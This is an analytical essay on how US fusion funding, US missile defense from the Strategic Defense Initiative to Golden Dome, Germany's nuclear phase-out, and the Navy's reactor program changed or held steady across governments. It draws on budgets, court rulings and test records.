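The Department of Energy set up a separate Office of Fusion in a November 2025 reorganization, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE looks to invest in nuclear fusion office*. In June 2026, the department published a final roadmap that aims for commercial fusion power in the mid-2030s. The department's *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* states that the plan does not commit it to any particular level of funding.

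Marshall's *DOE unveils road map to develop fusion for electricity* (2026) reports that the 2027 request would cut fusion by about $40 million overall. House appropriators refused the $10 million requested for the new office and put more into the existing fusion program instead, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

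In September 2026, leading members of the House science committee from both parties introduced an industry-backed $10 billion fusion bill, according to Heatmap News' *House Science Leaders Introduce a $10 Billion Fusion Bill* (2026). As with Carter's 1980 law, the money would depend on later votes.

The shift toward private companies began before Trump's return, since the Energy Department already had $45 million for partnerships with them in fiscal 2024, under Joe Biden. The attempt to cut ITER funding so deeply is better evidence that the change of administration affected policy, because Biden's administration had supported the project and Trump's asked for the cut within months of taking office. But in June 2024 the ITER organization had proposed another delay in starting the machine, which gave any new administration a reason to reconsider.

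### Did outside events drive the program?

Conn argued in 1999 that outside events had caused every large rise and fall in fusion funding, while scientific progress had brought only small increases. His argument fits the mid-1990s, when Congress cut the American program by more than a third while TFTR and a European machine made a major advance, each producing more than 10 megawatts of fusion power for several seconds.

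The National Ignition Facility is a giant laser at Livermore built to ignite fusion fuel. Researchers had asked for such a laser since the mid-1980s, but nuclear weapons designers generally opposed it, preferring to spend the money on underground tests. After the United States stopped those tests in 1992, the designers needed another way to study their weapons and began to support the laser.

The Geneva summit fits the argument less well. It led to ITER, but by Conn's own figures the program's funding fell from about $450 million to $360 million over the following years. Conn also lists recessions, wars, elections and changes in oil prices as outside events. At least one of these is usually under way, so it would be easy to find a cause for any budget change after the fact.

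The return to ITER is a fairer test because Conn wrote before it happened. The case for rejoining rested on a cheaper design, better understanding of plasma turbulence and unusual agreement among scientists, although the partners' timetable for choosing a site added urgency. No oil shock or summit forced the decision. Yet Bush requested only $12 million for ITER in his first budget after deciding to rejoin. In December 2022, a Livermore laser experiment produced more fusion energy than the laser delivered to its target for the first time, but the Energy Department's fusion budget stayed at $790 million in 2024 and 2025.

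A narrower version of Conn's claim therefore seems right. Scientific results have helped determine which machines the government backs, including the choice of tokamaks over mirrors, but they have rarely led to much more funding. Two of the outside events he blames for setbacks were elections. Reagan's victory in 1980 ended the plan for a demonstration plant, but funding kept rising for several years. The 1994 election led to much deeper cuts, even though the president stayed in office.

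## US missile defense from the Strategic Defense Initiative to Golden Dome

Congress has funded missile defense every year since fiscal 1985, but the seven presidents in that time have wanted it to stop very different attacks. Ronald Reagan wanted protection from a Soviet first strike. His successors planned for an accidental launch or a few missiles from North Korea or Iran, until Donald Trump called in 2025 for a shield against every kind of missile from any country.

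Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which fly more than 5,500 kilometers, are the hardest targets for missile defense. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) divides their flight into three phases. For the first three to five minutes, the engines burn brightly and the missile is easy to see, but an interceptor has to be close by to reach it in time. The warhead then coasts through space, which takes 20 to 30 minutes if it was launched from North Korea. Because there is no air to slow them, lightweight decoys travel alongside it at the same speed. The last phase, back in the atmosphere, takes less than a minute, so a defender needs interceptors near every place it wants to protect.

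| Plan | Attack to stop | Main technology | What the next administration did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan, 1983 | Soviet first strike | Thousands of interceptors on the ground and in space | Scaled the plan down |
| George H. W. Bush, 1991 | Accidental or unauthorized launch | Hundreds of interceptors on the ground and in space | Dropped the space interceptors, kept research |
| Clinton, 1993 | Shorter-range missiles fired at troops and allies; later, a few ICBMs | Regional defenses, with ground-based ICBM interceptors in development | Kept both, left the treaty that limited them |
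| George W. Bush, 2002 | A few ICBMs from North Korea, Iran or Iraq | Interceptors in Alaska and California, more planned in Poland | Kept the American sites, replaced the Polish one |
| Obama, 2009 | Iranian missiles aimed at Europe; a few ICBMs | Navy interceptors at sea and in Europe, plus the American sites | Kept both |
| Trump, 2019 | Mainly North Korean ICBMs | Navy and Army interceptors as extra layers over the United States | Left out the extra layers |
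| Biden, 2022 | Mainly North Korean ICBMs | Better ground-based interceptors | Made them part of Golden Dome |
| Trump, 2025 | Any missile attack, including from Russia or China | Interceptors and sensors on land, at sea and in space | Not yet known |

### From Reagan's shield to Clinton's deferral

Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on March 23, 1983, and warned that it could take "years, probably decades" (Bingen, *The End of Sanctuary*). According to *Budgetary and Technical Implications of the Administration’s Plan for National Missile Defense* (Forden and Hall, 2000), researchers studied everything from orbiting laser stations to interceptors with nuclear warheads. They also worked on "hit-to-kill," the method today's interceptors use, in which an interceptor destroys a warhead by colliding with it. The collision is so fast that a 50-pound interceptor can strike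 with the energy of more than a ton of explosive.

Congress gave Reagan less money for missile defense than he wanted. The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16* shows that he requested $20 billion for fiscal 1985 through 1989 and received $14.7 billion.

The first major change of purpose came under a president of the same party. In January 1991, as the Cold War was ending, George H. W. Bush replaced Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against a massive Soviet attack with a plan to defend against limited strikes. The Soviet Union broke up that December, which made the original plan even harder to justify.

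The Clinton administration redirected SDI rather than ending it, although Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026) describes the program as having ended under Clinton after ten years and $30 billion. Funding fell from $3.8 billion in fiscal 1993 to $2.8 billion in 1994 but then held steady. Clinton gave priority to defenses against shorter-range missiles, like those Iraq had fired in the 1991 Gulf War. Work on a national missile defense continued only as research, because officials expected intelligence agencies to notice any new ICBM program in time to respond.

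Republicans, who won Congress in 1994, disagreed. For fiscal 1996 through 1998, Clinton requested $8.3 billion and Congress provided $10.9 billion. In 1998, a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld warned that new missiles could appear with little notice, and North Korea tried to put a satellite into orbit with a long-range rocket. Forden and Hall, who worked at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), note that the intelligence agencies shortened their estimate of the warning time.

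The National Missile Defense Act of 1999, which Clinton signed, made it US policy to deploy a defense against limited attacks "as soon as is technologically possible." The law set no date and did not define when the technology would be ready.

The Clinton administration planned to field 20 interceptors in Alaska by 2005, 100 by 2007 and up to 250 at two sites by 2011. *Official Projections of NMD Costs Rise by Billions* (Boese, 2000) reports that for months the Pentagon had given only one figure, the $12.7 billion budgeted through 2005. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the first 100 interceptors would cost nearly $30 billion through 2015, and the whole plan nearly $49 billion. Two of the first three attempts to hit a target failed. On September 1, 2000, Clinton left the deployment decision to the next president, saying he lacked enough confidence in the technology. Two years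 later, George W. Bush ordered deployment under the same law.

### The end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Clinton's Alaska site would have violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty unless Russia agreed to amend it. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed the treaty in 1972, reasoning that neither would need to keep adding missiles if neither could block the other's. The Heritage Foundation's *Ground-Based Interceptors 20 Years On* explains that the treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and that a 1974 agreement reduced the limit to one site.

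The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty constrained several presidents. In 1985 Reagan's administration claimed that the treaty permitted tests of new kinds of space weapons, but Congress refused to fund tests that the traditional reading prohibited. Clinton tried to negotiate an amendment, but Russia refused.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let either party leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The Senate had approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2, but Bush did not ask it to approve the withdrawal. Thirty-two members of the House sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case.

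The change of president very probably caused the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Clinton had wanted to amend the treaty, whereas Bush had campaigned on building a larger defense with or without Russian consent. Al Gore, Bush's opponent in 2000, would probably have kept negotiating. The attacks of September 11, 2001, made withdrawal politically easier, although the attackers had used no missiles. The treaty strictly limited interceptors, but only while each president chose to stay in it.

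Russia responded by abandoning the START II treaty, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never taken effect. The American Physical Society argues that US interceptors also give China a reason to build more missiles, and China may be building several hundred new silos. It is hard to tell how much of that expansion is a response to missile defense, since China has other reasons to want a larger arsenal.

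### Deploying before testing was complete

In December 2002 Bush ordered the military to begin fielding interceptors by the end of 2004. Six days before the announcement, a test had failed because the kill vehicle, the part that collides with the warhead, did not separate from its rocket. The Pentagon normally requires a weapon to pass realistic operational tests before full production. But that year the defense secretary gave the Missile Defense Agency special authority to deploy new equipment as soon as it could, according to *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, an assessment by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E.

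Clinton's schedule had already called for buying all of the first 100 interceptors before the first operational test flight. CBO, as quoted by AIP, called this "an extreme example of production overlapping development." It warned that such overlap can raise costs and even delay deployment, because engineers may find design flaws only after factories have built the weapon. A more traditional schedule would have put the first interceptors in place by the end of 2008 and left more time to work on telling warheads from decoys.

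Crews installed the first interceptor in a silo in Alaska in July 2004. The interceptors failed to launch in the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005.

The American Physical Society counts 11 targets destroyed in 20 interceptor tests since 1999. Early prototypes destroyed five targets in eight attempts through December 2002. The deployed models did worse at first, destroying two targets in eight attempts between December 2004 and July 2013. Five of those attempts failed outright, and a sixth, in September 2006, struck only a glancing blow. All four attempts since July 2013 have succeeded, in June 2014, May 2017, March 2019 and December 2023. The testing office lists no intercept attempt in fiscal 2025, only a June 2025 exercise in which the system tracked a real target and simulated the interception.

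Early deployment affected reliability. In one of the 2010 failures, vibration disturbed the guidance system of a newer kill vehicle, but the agency had already put interceptors with that design into silos. It did not demonstrate a fix until 2014. In 2012 the National Academies recommended a complete overhaul with new interceptors and sensors. According to the American Physical Society, the Pentagon apparently thought starting over was infeasible, and it made incremental repairs instead.

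Even the successful tests were easier than a real attack. Only two of the 20 used targets with the range of an ICBM, and only one involved firing more than one interceptor. As of 2021, none had included complex decoys. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, and a failure is embarrassing, so the agency has reason to test rarely and to make the tests easy. The Navy's Trident II missile, by comparison, flew dozens of times before deployment and still flies about five times a year.

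The American Physical Society describes the fleet as 44 "low-reliability interceptors" that could handle only the simplest attacks. The Pentagon's testing office is more favorable, finding that the system can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures if all its sensors are available. The two assessments mostly agree about simple attacks, but North Korea may launch a more complex one.

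### The case for a partial defense

Defenders of the 2002 decision point out that the alternative was no defense. One nuclear warhead could kill a million people in a large city, so even an unreliable interceptor might be worth having. Officials also thought North Korea might have a working ICBM before testers were satisfied with the interceptor. North Korea had surprised the intelligence agencies in 1998, and they could not promise more warning next time.

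Firing several interceptors at each warhead can also make up for some of their unreliability. If each had a 55 percent chance of hitting its target, roughly the test record, then firing four at one warhead would give about a 96 percent chance of at least one hit. At that rate, 44 interceptors could engage 11 warheads. But the calculation assumes that each interceptor succeeds or fails independently, and a shared design flaw or a convincing decoy could make all four miss.

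North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and an ICBM in July 2017. CBO's slower schedule would have produced a defense almost nine years before that ICBM test, so in hindsight the United States had time to wait. Officials could not have known this in 2002, and fielding a few interceptors as a precaution was defensible. Installing about 30 of them by 2010, when the newer model had not yet hit a target, is harder to defend.

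### Europe and the search for a better interceptor

George W. Bush planned to put ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to stop long-range missiles from Iran. In September 2009 Barack Obama replaced this plan with smaller Navy interceptors, first on ships and later at bases in Romania and Poland. He cited new intelligence that Iran was making faster progress on short- and medium-range missiles than on ICBMs. Critics thought he was also trying to improve relations with Russia, which had objected to the original sites.

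The change of president only partly explains the reversal. Robert Gates, who had recommended the original plan as Bush's defense secretary, stayed on under Obama and recommended the replacement. Obama also limited the American sites to 30 interceptors in 2009, then decided in 2013 to expand to 44 in response to new North Korean weapons tests.

Under Obama the agency had also begun work on a better kill vehicle, which Trump's administration canceled in 2019. According to Defense Daily's *GAO Finds MDA Had Numerous Warnings About RKV Issues, Costs Tripled*, the agency and its contractors had not dealt adequately with technical risks that experts had repeatedly warned about. The Pentagon started over with a new design, the Next Generation Interceptor. Joe Biden's administration kept it, and the agency is still developing it.

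Trump and Biden differed more over where to use other interceptors. Trump's 2019 review proposed also using the Navy's interceptors and an Army system called THAAD to defend American territory. A Navy interceptor hit an ICBM-range target in November 2020, though under very favorable conditions. Biden's 2022 review concentrated on the ground-based system and did not mention using the other two to defend American territory.

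### Golden Dome

Trump ordered a much larger system on January 27, 2025, a week after returning to office, and soon named it Golden Dome. In May he said it would cost $175 billion. AP (2026) reports that he expected it to be "fully operational" before his term ends in January 2029.

The change of president clearly explains the timing of Golden Dome, but Congress had already taken steps toward a broader missile defense. In 2016 it removed the word "limited" from its description of the attacks that US defenses should stop, and in a 2023 law it ordered a study of space-based missile defense.

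Space interceptors are attractive because they could hit a missile while its engines are still burning. But they keep moving around the Earth, so a defender needs a great many to have a few in the right place. The American Physical Society estimates that stopping one North Korean missile of an older, liquid-fueled type would take at least 400 interceptors. The need for so many is the main reason cost estimates are high.

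| Date | Estimate | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $175 billion | Trump's announced plan | NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) |
| May 2025 | Up to $542 billion | Space-based parts alone, over 20 years | NPR |
| March 2026 | $185 billion | The Pentagon's program, over ten years | Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) |
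| May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | A system that meets the aims of Trump's order, over 20 years | Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) |

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says outside analysts are pricing the wrong design. He may be right, but the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had little information to work with. It received its first briefing from his office only in late September, according to *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026). Even the system CBO priced at $1.2 trillion would let some missiles through in a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

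The program's immediate goal has already shrunk. In September 2026, Guetlein said the first stage would use existing technology to defend against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes on national leaders. The Pentagon aims to have it working by summer 2028. A second stage, with newer technology, is due in 2035, more than six years after Trump leaves office. So the two very different cost figures may both be reasonable, but for different systems. Twelve contractors have passed the first ground tests for space interceptors, and flight tests should begin in 2027.

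Golden Dome's funding is less secure than that of the older programs. All of its first $24.4 billion came through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a Senate majority pass spending without votes from the other party. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $17.1 billion through reconciliation and $398 million through the regular budget. Senate Republican leader John Thune indicated in September that another reconciliation bill was unlikely, and Democrats will control both chambers from January.

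Senate appropriators proposed an extra $9.4 billion in regular funding in November, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). They support Golden Dome but want to move its money into existing accounts and get an independent cost estimate. Moving the money might make the project less distinct, but it would also make the work easier to continue under another name. Waterman (2026) reports in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* that a former defense official doubts the project will outlast Trump's presidency, partly because of its price and its close association with him.

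### Steady funding without a steady strategy

The Missile Defense Agency and its predecessors received $181.5 billion from fiscal 1985 through 2016. Funding of about $10 billion a year since then brings the total to roughly $270 billion through 2025, or about $300 billion including 2026 and the initial funding for Golden Dome. These sums are not adjusted for inflation. In *US Expenditures on Ballistic Missile Defense Through Fiscal Year 2021*, von Hippel (2021) calculated a total of $377 billion in 2020 dollars, including several programs from before 1983.

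From fiscal 1987 to 2000, annual funding for missile defense stayed between $2.8 billion and $4.1 billion, but the program's goals changed repeatedly. The government gave up on stopping a Soviet first strike, planned and then abandoned a smaller shield in space, turned to regional defenses and finally prepared to build interceptors in Alaska. The technology and contractors lasted longer than the goals, as they did with NASA's Moon rockets.

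Some of these changes were sensible. Continuing to build Reagan's shield after the Soviet Union collapsed would have been a mistake, even though it would have kept policy consistent. Golden Dome and the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty depended more on who won the presidency.

Steady funding did not protect testing either. Clinton made deployment depend on test results, while Bush set a deployment date and let testing continue afterward. In December 2024, after about two decades of deployment, the Missile Defense Agency had a budget of roughly $10 billion a year, but the Pentagon's testing office rejected the agency's test plan because it did not provide enough resources for future flight tests.

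## Germany's nuclear phase-out, extension and final shutdown

A German chancellor usually has to bargain over major policy changes, because one party rarely wins a majority in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. Parties that want to govern together first negotiate a written agreement on what their government will do. A US president takes office without such an agreement, and George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking the Senate. In Germany, a small party can make one policy a condition of joining the government, and in 1998 the Greens demanded an end to nuclear power.

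The reactors in dispute were working commercial plants, unlike the unbuilt breeder at Clinch River, so the government also had to deal with their owners' property rights.

### From the 2000 agreement to the last shutdown

The coalition of the Greens and the larger Social Democratic Party (SPD) reached an agreement with the electricity companies in June 2000, and it became law in April 2002. The law gave each reactor a fixed allowance of electricity it could still generate, based on a total operating life of about 32 years, and the reactor had to close once it had used up that allowance. Companies could transfer allowances from older plants to newer ones, so the law set no final shutdown date.

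Angela Merkel became chancellor in 2005. Her Christian Democrats (CDU) and their Bavarian sister party, the CSU, wanted the reactors to run longer, but they governed with the SPD, which insisted on keeping the 2002 law. After the 2009 election Merkel replaced the SPD with the Free Democrats (FDP), a pro-business party that also favored nuclear power. In late 2010 the new coalition increased the allowances by an average of about 12 years of output, with eight years for the seven oldest reactors and fourteen for the other ten.

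The accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant began on March 11, 2011. Three days later Merkel suspended the extension. Her government ordered the oldest reactors to shut down for three months, and eight never restarted. World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim* (2016) notes that she acted without independent advice on the safety of the plants. That summer the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 to withdraw the 2010 allowances and set fixed closing dates for the first time. Most of the opponents belonged to the Left party, which wanted a faster exit.

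By 2022 three reactors remained, all due to close that December. Russia had cut gas deliveries to Europe after invading Ukraine, and the governing coalition of the SPD, Greens and FDP disagreed about whether to keep the reactors available for longer. The Greens were willing to keep two in reserve for a few months, while the FDP wanted all three to run into 2024. In October Chancellor Olaf Scholz of the SPD settled the dispute by letting all three run until April 15, 2023, without new fuel.

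| Date | Governing parties | Decision | Reactors still allowed to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2002 | SPD, Greens | Close each reactor once it uses up its allowance | 19 |
| December 2010 | CDU/CSU, FDP | Add about 12 years on average | 17 |
| August 2011 | CDU/CSU, FDP | Close eight for good, the rest by the end of 2022 | 9 |
| Late 2022 | SPD, Greens, FDP | Extend the last three by three and a half months | 3 |
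| April 2023 | SPD, Greens, FDP | Close Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2 | 0 |

Turnover explains the 2002 law and the 2010 extension, although the extension came from a change of coalition partner under the same chancellor. The 2011 reversal involved no turnover, but fear of losing power may have contributed. Merkel suspended the extension 13 days before an election in Baden-Württemberg, a state that the CDU had governed since 1953. The party lost the state government to the Greens. Merkel said that an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk. Both the election and the accident gave her a reason to suspend the extension, so the timing can't show which mattered more.

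### What the reversal cost the government

Three of the four large electricity companies challenged the 2011 law in the Federal Constitutional Court. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) upheld most of the law. The judges ruled that the government had not expropriated the companies, because it had acquired nothing from them. They also ruled that legislators could respond to Fukushima even though the accident had revealed no new danger in German plants.

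The companies won on two narrower points. The fixed dates prevented two of them, RWE and Vattenfall, from using substantial parts of their 2002 allowances. Those allowances deserved strong protection because the government had granted them in return for the companies' loss of unlimited operating rights. The companies could also recover investments they had made in reliance on the extension before the government suspended it. According to a draft settlement contract from Germany's environment ministry, this covered investments made between October 28, 2010, and March 16, 2011.

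The judges gave the extra allowances from 2010 much less protection. The court's summary, *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), explains that these allowances came from a political decision and did not compensate the companies for anything. The extension was also too recent for the companies to have fully adapted to it. The government therefore did not have to pay for the profits the companies would have earned in the additional years.

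The Federal Constitutional Court gave parliament until June 2018 to fix the law. Parliament's first attempt never took effect because it depended on a formal decision that the European Commission never issued. The court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) found that the new rules would have been inadequate anyway, because they required companies to try to sell their unused allowances first without knowing what terms they would have to accept.

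In March 2021 the government and the companies settled for about €2.43 billion. Bundesumweltministerium's *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU* gives these federal payments:

| Company | For electricity it could no longer generate | For investments that lost their value |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425 million | None |
| RWE | €860 million | €20 million |
| EnBW | None | €80 million |
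| E.ON | None | €42.5 million |
| Total | €2,285 million | €142.5 million |

In return, the companies dropped all their lawsuits and a pending arbitration case. About 94 percent of the money compensated them for the broken 2002 bargain, and 6 percent was for investments that relied on the 2010 extension. E.ON received €42.5 million, although it had put its own investments at several hundred million euros in a statement that Flux Energie's *E.ON welcomes ruling by Federal Constitutional Court on the 13th amendment* reprints.

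Property rights thus made the reversal more expensive but did not prevent it. The 2011 law had provided no compensation, and the companies waited ten years for the money. When the settlement came, the ministries said it had "no consequences for the nuclear phase-out" (Amelang, 2021, *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros in nuclear exit compensation*). Having to pay more, and immediately, might have made Merkel's government hesitate, but probably not in the weeks after Fukushima.

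A separate case cost the government more. It had introduced a tax of €145 per gram of nuclear fuel along with the extension, and kept the tax after withdrawing the extension. According to the Federal Constitutional Court (2017), the tax had raised €6.285 billion by the end of 2016. The court declared it void in April 2017 because the federal government had no power to create this type of tax. The ruling entitled the companies to refunds, but these were not compensation for the phase-out.

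### Could Germany reopen a reactor?

Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat who became chancellor in May 2025, called the phase-out "a serious strategic mistake" on January 15, 2026, according to the Spanish industry group Foro Nuclear's *Germany's Chancellor Merz says the nuclear phaseout was a "huge mistake"* (2026). Two months later he told reporters, "The decision is irreversible," and said he regretted it. Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree* (2026) reports that this contradicted members of his own party.

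Merz's coalition explains much of his position. He governs with the SPD, which opposes nuclear power. To change the law without the SPD, he would need votes from the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), and he has ruled out working with that party, according to DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026).

In spring 2026 the AfD proposed stopping the dismantling of nine reactors and appointing experts to study how to restart them. Every other party on the Bundestag's environment committee voted against the proposal in May, including the CDU/CSU. The committee's report, Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Klimaschutz, Naturschutz und nukleare Sicherheit* (2026), records the main claims:

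- The AfD cited KernD, a nuclear industry association, which thinks the most recently closed plants could restart in about three years for €1 billion to €3 billion each.
- It also cited the Radiant Energy Group, a Chicago consultancy, for an estimate of about €18 billion. The AfD wanted to restart about 12 gigawatts, which would make the cost roughly €1.5 billion per gigawatt.
- The Greens objected that lobby groups had produced these figures and that the plants' operators wanted to continue dismantling, as their permits allow.
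- The SPD pointed out that dismantling was well advanced even at the three plants closed in 2023. At some other sites, crews were already taking apart reactor vessels or would soon begin.

The Greens also cited Flamanville 3, a French reactor whose cost rose from €3.3 billion to €23.7 billion. The comparison is weak because Flamanville was a new plant, while a restart would reuse buildings and equipment. Flamanville still shows that early nuclear cost estimates can be far too low, and a half-dismantled reactor may also have unexpected problems.

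In June a group of former plant managers told the government that restarting reactors was technically feasible. They cited a report by Radiant and the German pro-nuclear group Nuklearia, which concluded that up to 14 reactors could return. In their letter, described in World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026), the managers conceded that operators have no interest in running reactors again under current rules, but they thought other investors might step in if the law changed.

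The Radiant report assumed that dismantling would stop in January 2027, but there is no sign of that. A government report in late November 2026 found that operators could meet their dismantling obligations for the next three financial years, according to the Bundestag's *Bericht zum Rückbau von Atomkraftwerken vorgelegt* (2026). Restarting one of the newest plants may still be possible, but it looks very unlikely because it would require a new law, a willing owner, new safety reviews and a different majority in the Bundestag, and the next regular election is not due until 2029.

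New small reactors are not a quick substitute. The head of RWE has said that a private company could not currently justify investing in them. In September, ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026) reported that specialists in Germany's economy ministry doubted that small reactors were ready for the market. The debate continues, partly because other European countries are returning to nuclear power. In early December, Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) described Germany's course as the big open question.

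### Wasteful swings or one interruption?

Critics of German policy say the country kept changing its mind and wasted working power plants. The best evidence for the waste is *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), by the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha. The paper uses hourly data and machine learning to estimate how other power plants would have run without the 2011 closures. It finds that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

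Most of that cost came from deaths caused by air pollution, so the total depends heavily on the monetary value the economists assigned to a life. Even their low estimate for a single year exceeds the whole 2021 settlement, which compensated the plants' owners but not the people who breathed the extra pollution.

Replacing all the electricity from Germany's last three reactors with gas or lignite power would raise the country's greenhouse gas emissions by roughly 2 to 4 percent. The reactors generated about 33 terawatt-hours in 2022. Gas plants emit around 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and lignite plants around 1 ton, so the switch would add about 13 million tons a year with gas or 33 million with lignite, compared with Germany's total emissions of about 750 million tons in 2022. The actual increase was probably smaller, because wind, solar and imports replaced some of the output.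 Germany burned less coal in 2023 than in 2022, but demand for electricity also fell, so the decline in coal use does not show that the closures had no effect on emissions.

The other reading is that Germans decided to give up nuclear power around 2000 and departed from the plan only once, in 2010. The dates support this. The last three reactors began commercial operation in 1988 and 1989, so a 32-year operating life would have ended in 2020 or 2021, and transferred allowances could have extended that somewhat. They closed in 2023. According to the Constitutional Court's judgment, three of the eight reactors shut down in 2011 had no 2002 allowance left by October 2015. Transfers to other plants may explain part of that.

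Opinion polls from the last months of the phase-out fit this reading less well. In August 2022, an infratest dimap poll for the public broadcaster ARD found that only 15 percent of voters wanted to close the last reactors that December as planned, while 41 percent favored running them a few months longer and another 41 percent favored long-term use. In April 2023, days before the shutdown, most voters no longer supported the exit, with 59 percent calling it wrong and 34 percent calling it right. High energy prices probably influenced those answers, and support for keeping existing plants open doesn't necessarily mean support for building new ones.

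The second reading therefore describes the law better than it describes public opinion. The 2002 schedule survived several changes of government and stayed in place after it lost majority support. By 2022 the operators had spent a decade preparing to close the plants. They had not ordered fuel for later years, and the SPD told the Bundestag committee that the last three plants had gone 14 years without a full periodic safety review. Running them much longer would have required new fuel, inspections and parliamentary votes.

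## The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program and its safety record

While Germany was closing its last power reactors, the US Navy was operating nearly a hundred reactors. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, better known as Naval Reactors, designs, runs and disposes of the reactors on US submarines and aircraft carriers. It has kept much the same structure under every president since Harry Truman.

Reactors are most valuable on submarines. Diesel engines need air, so a diesel submarine can stay fully hidden only while its batteries last. A reactor needs no air, and the main limit on a nuclear submarine's patrol is how much food it can carry.

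### Rickover and the order that followed him

Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineer, studied reactor technology at Oak Ridge in 1946 and took charge of the Navy's new nuclear power branch on August 4, 1948. By 1949 he had arranged to work for both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission. He hired two companies to develop different reactor designs. The submarine Nautilus went to sea in 1955 with a reactor cooled by pressurized water, and Seawolf followed in 1957 with one cooled by liquid metal. Pressurized water worked better in practice, and every later US nuclear warship has used it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026), Rickover also led the development of Shippingport, the first full-scale commercial nuclear plant in the United States.

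Rickover, the program's founder, ran it for more than 33 years. Powerful friends in Congress pressed the Navy to promote him in 1953 after it had twice passed him over, and later administrations kept extending his service past the usual retirement age. Ronald Reagan's Navy secretary, John Lehman, stopped the extensions, and Rickover retired on January 31, 1982, at 82, a year after Reagan took office. The change of administration probably ended his career.

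The day after Rickover left, Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which kept Rickover's system in place and, according to the Naval Reactors Historical Association's *History of Naval Reactors*, formally institutionalized the organization. The order (Reagan Library, 1982) puts a single director in charge of the program's Navy and Energy Department halves. The director must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion, has direct access to both secretaries, and serves for eight years.

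A later president could have revoked that order without Congress. In October 1984, Congress prevented this by passing a law that keeps the order in force "until changed by law" (U.S. Code, 2012). Congress reenacted the rule in December 2025 as the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* section (2025).

The director's eight-year term is not guaranteed, because the secretaries of energy and the Navy can jointly end or extend it without giving a reason, and the president can fire both secretaries. The dates below come from the program's own overview, Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025).

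| Director | In office | Years | Presidents during that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyman Rickover | August 1948 to January 1982 | 33.5 | 8 |
| Kinnaird McKee | February 1982 to October 1988 | 6.7 | 1 |
| Bruce DeMars | October 1988 to September 1996 | 7.9 | 3 |
| Frank Bowman | September 1996 to November 2004 | 8.1 | 2 |
| Kirkland Donald | November 2004 to November 2012 | 8.0 | 2 |
| John Richardson | November 2012 to August 2015 | 2.8 | 1 |
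| James Caldwell | August 2015 to January 2024 | 8.4 | 3 |
| William Houston | Since January 2024 | | 2 so far |

A new president has inherited the program's director seven times since 1982, and each time the director stayed for at least the president's first year. In February 2025 Donald Trump's administration removed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Navy's top officer but kept Houston, the program's director.

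Two directors left well before their eight years were up. McKee retired 15 months early. Richardson left after less than three years to become the Navy's top officer, under the same president who had approved his appointment as director, so the eight-year term has not stopped an administration from promoting a director out of the job.

Politics can also delay a successor. The Senate took about six months to confirm Houston because one senator was blocking all military promotions over an unrelated Pentagon travel policy, according to Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To Lead Naval Reactors*. Caldwell stayed past his term, so the program was never without a director.

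### The accident record

By December 2024, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's reactors had operated for a combined total of more than 7,600 years, and its ships had traveled over 177 million miles on nuclear power. According to the program, "there has never been a reactor accident," nor any release of radioactivity that harmed people's health or the environment.

The Navy's reactor safety record is very good, but the absence of accidents alone doesn't show that the risk is close to zero. When an event has never happened in a large number of trials, a standard statistical rule puts its highest plausible rate at about three divided by that number. Here that would be one accident in roughly 2,500 reactor-years. At that rate, the Navy's 97 operating reactors would have an accident about every 26 years on average. The true rate may be far lower.

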